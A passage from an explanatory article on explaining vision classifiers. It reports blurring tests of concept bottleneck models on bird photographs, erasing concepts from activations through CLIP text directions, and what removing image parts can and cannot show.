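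Removing the beak's pixels from a photograph avoids one consequence of this mixing, because the network's activations then can't contain any information from those pixels. But they can still contain other information that implies a certain kind of beak.

### Blurring the parts of birds

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species. They examined concept bottleneck models. Unlike the classifiers that ACE and OCCAM explain, these models learn labelled concepts during training, score each image for concepts such as "curved beak", and use the concepts to predict the species, so the explanation is supposed to be part of the prediction.

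Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird corresponding to each concept labeled as present in the image. If the score for "curved beak" comes from the beak, blurring the beak should lower that score. As controls, they blurred a random region or an unrelated part.

The first of the two models compared, a concept embedding model (CEM), predicts the species from each concept's score and a list of numbers for that concept. The second computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so it can't combine evidence from across the bird.

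| Model | Fall in concept score | Extra fall compared with random region | Extra fall compared with unrelated part | Predicted species changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |
| Patch model (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |

The two rows use different scales, images and preparation, so the models can't be compared directly. In the first row, blurring the correct part lowered the concept score by only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part, yet CEM's predicted species changed in almost one in five cases. Someone reading the concept scores would see hardly any change and couldn't tell why the prediction changed.

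The extra numbers in CEM could explain this. A simple classifier trained only on CEM's concept scores identified 69.7% of the birds correctly, while CEM identified 76.9%, so CEM must use some information about species that is not in the scores. Blurring can alter this information and change the prediction even when the scores stay the same. But Saralajew and colleagues do not report how often blurring a random region changed the predicted species, so some of the 19.4% may be due to the blur itself.

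The patch model's scores did respond to blurring, but mostly for concepts on the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of its concepts by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135 and changed the predicted species in 13.9% of cases.

To find out what the model was using for the other concepts, Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that produced each score. This patch was close to the correct part 80% of the time for concepts on the head, but 18% of the time for concepts on the body, for which the model often used the head instead. So restricting a score to a small patch does not ensure that the patch shows the right part.

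Much of this comes from how the models learned their concepts. In the usual version of the collection, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is hidden. These labels agree with what annotators recorded for each photograph only about 82% of the time. A model that reported what annotators saw would score about 82%, but CEM scored 95%. The training rewards a model for recognising the species, often from its head, and then inferring the other concepts from the species.

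When Saralajew and colleagues trained the patch model on the labels for individual photographs, it relied less on the head. The correct patch was now near the right part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts. Training on these labels didn't help much with tails, where the figure was 8%.

As with CEM, removing the part has little effect on the concept scores of another kind of concept bottleneck model. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which that model's scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted. These models use evidence for the concept from the rest of the picture, or perhaps give the concept a high score whatever the picture shows.

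These percentages may not apply to an ordinary ResNet-50, because a classifier trained without concept labels is not rewarded in this way for filling in missing parts. But the tests of DINOv2 and CLIP show that networks can mix information between parts without being taught any of the analyst's concepts.

### Erasing the concept from the activations

If a network can infer a wheel from the rest of a van, one alternative to editing the photograph is to erase "wheel" from the network's activations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) does this for several concepts at once. This is a form of ablation inside the network, but the concepts come from text.

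One method averages CLIP's embeddings of captions about a concept to get a direction for that concept. A linear map translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, where the method erases the concept, and a second map translates the result back. The classifier then makes its prediction from the edited activations.

One of their three ways of erasing a concept changes the activations so that the erased concept scores zero and every other concept keeps its score. If z is the original list of activations, C holds the concept directions, and t is the list of desired scores, the new activations are

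r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t),

where G = CᵀC and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works when the directions overlap completely.

Suppose the activations are (2, 1), "wheel" is the vector (1, 0) and "tyre" is (0.6, 0.8). Their scores are 2 for "wheel" and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for "tyre". Setting the first activation to zero would erase "wheel", but it would also cut the score for "tyre" to 0.8, because the two concepts overlap. To keep "tyre" at 2, the second activation must rise from 1 to 2.5. Erasing "wheel" while preserving "tyre" therefore adds to one activation as well as removing the other.

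Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. No concept can be left out of either set. These sets resemble the sufficient and destroying sets that Ghorbani and colleagues used, and they can reveal combinations that OCCAM would miss because it removes concepts separately.

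In most of the cases they examined, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Some were sensible, such as "harbour" for ships, although a harbour is not part of a ship. Others were puzzling, such as a common explanation for ships that combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Sausages probably don't matter to the classifier, but a direction that CLIP associates with the word may overlap with something that does.

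"Sufficient" concepts also may not always guarantee the prediction. To save time, Canizales and colleagues erase all the other concepts at once and assume that putting some of them back won't change the prediction. They tested this assumption for correct and incorrect classifications, and it held in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks.

Erasing a concept from the activations tests whether the network's later layers depend on that direction, whichever pixels it came from, while removing the wheel from the photograph tests whether the network depends on those pixels. If a network infers wheels from vans, its prediction could stay the same when the wheel is removed but change when the wheel concept is erased.

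### What a removal can establish when the context gives the part away

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a van a score of 0.90. Without its wheels, the van scores 0.86. With the wheels visible but most of the body hidden, it scores 0.80, and with both hidden it scores 0.20. Removing the wheels lowers the score by 0.04 when the body is visible and by 0.60 when most of it is hidden. OCCAM would report the drop of 0.04, and a reader might conclude that the network hardly uses wheels.

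The 0.04 correctly measures what the wheels add to everything else in this photograph. It does not measure how strongly the network responds to wheels, or whether the body matters because it implies that wheels are there. An analyst who removed the wheels and the body separately would get a small drop for each and might miss most of the evidence.

A large drop in the score is easier to interpret. If removing the wheels lowers the score far more than removing an equally large area of the van and filling it in the same way, the wheel pixels probably provide something that the network can't get from the rest of the image. The result doesn't identify what that is. It could be the wheels' round shape, their dark colour or the contact between the tyres and the road.

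Replacing a part can reveal more than removing it, because a model may infer a missing part from the context, whereas a replacement contradicts the context. An analyst could paint a bird's red wing blue and leave its head unchanged. If the model's score for "red wing" stays high, its evidence must come from something other than the wing's colour. If the score drops sharply, the wing's colour matters even when the head suggests a red-winged species. An analyst could similarly replace the basketball players' jerseys with plain shirts and leave the ball and court unchanged.
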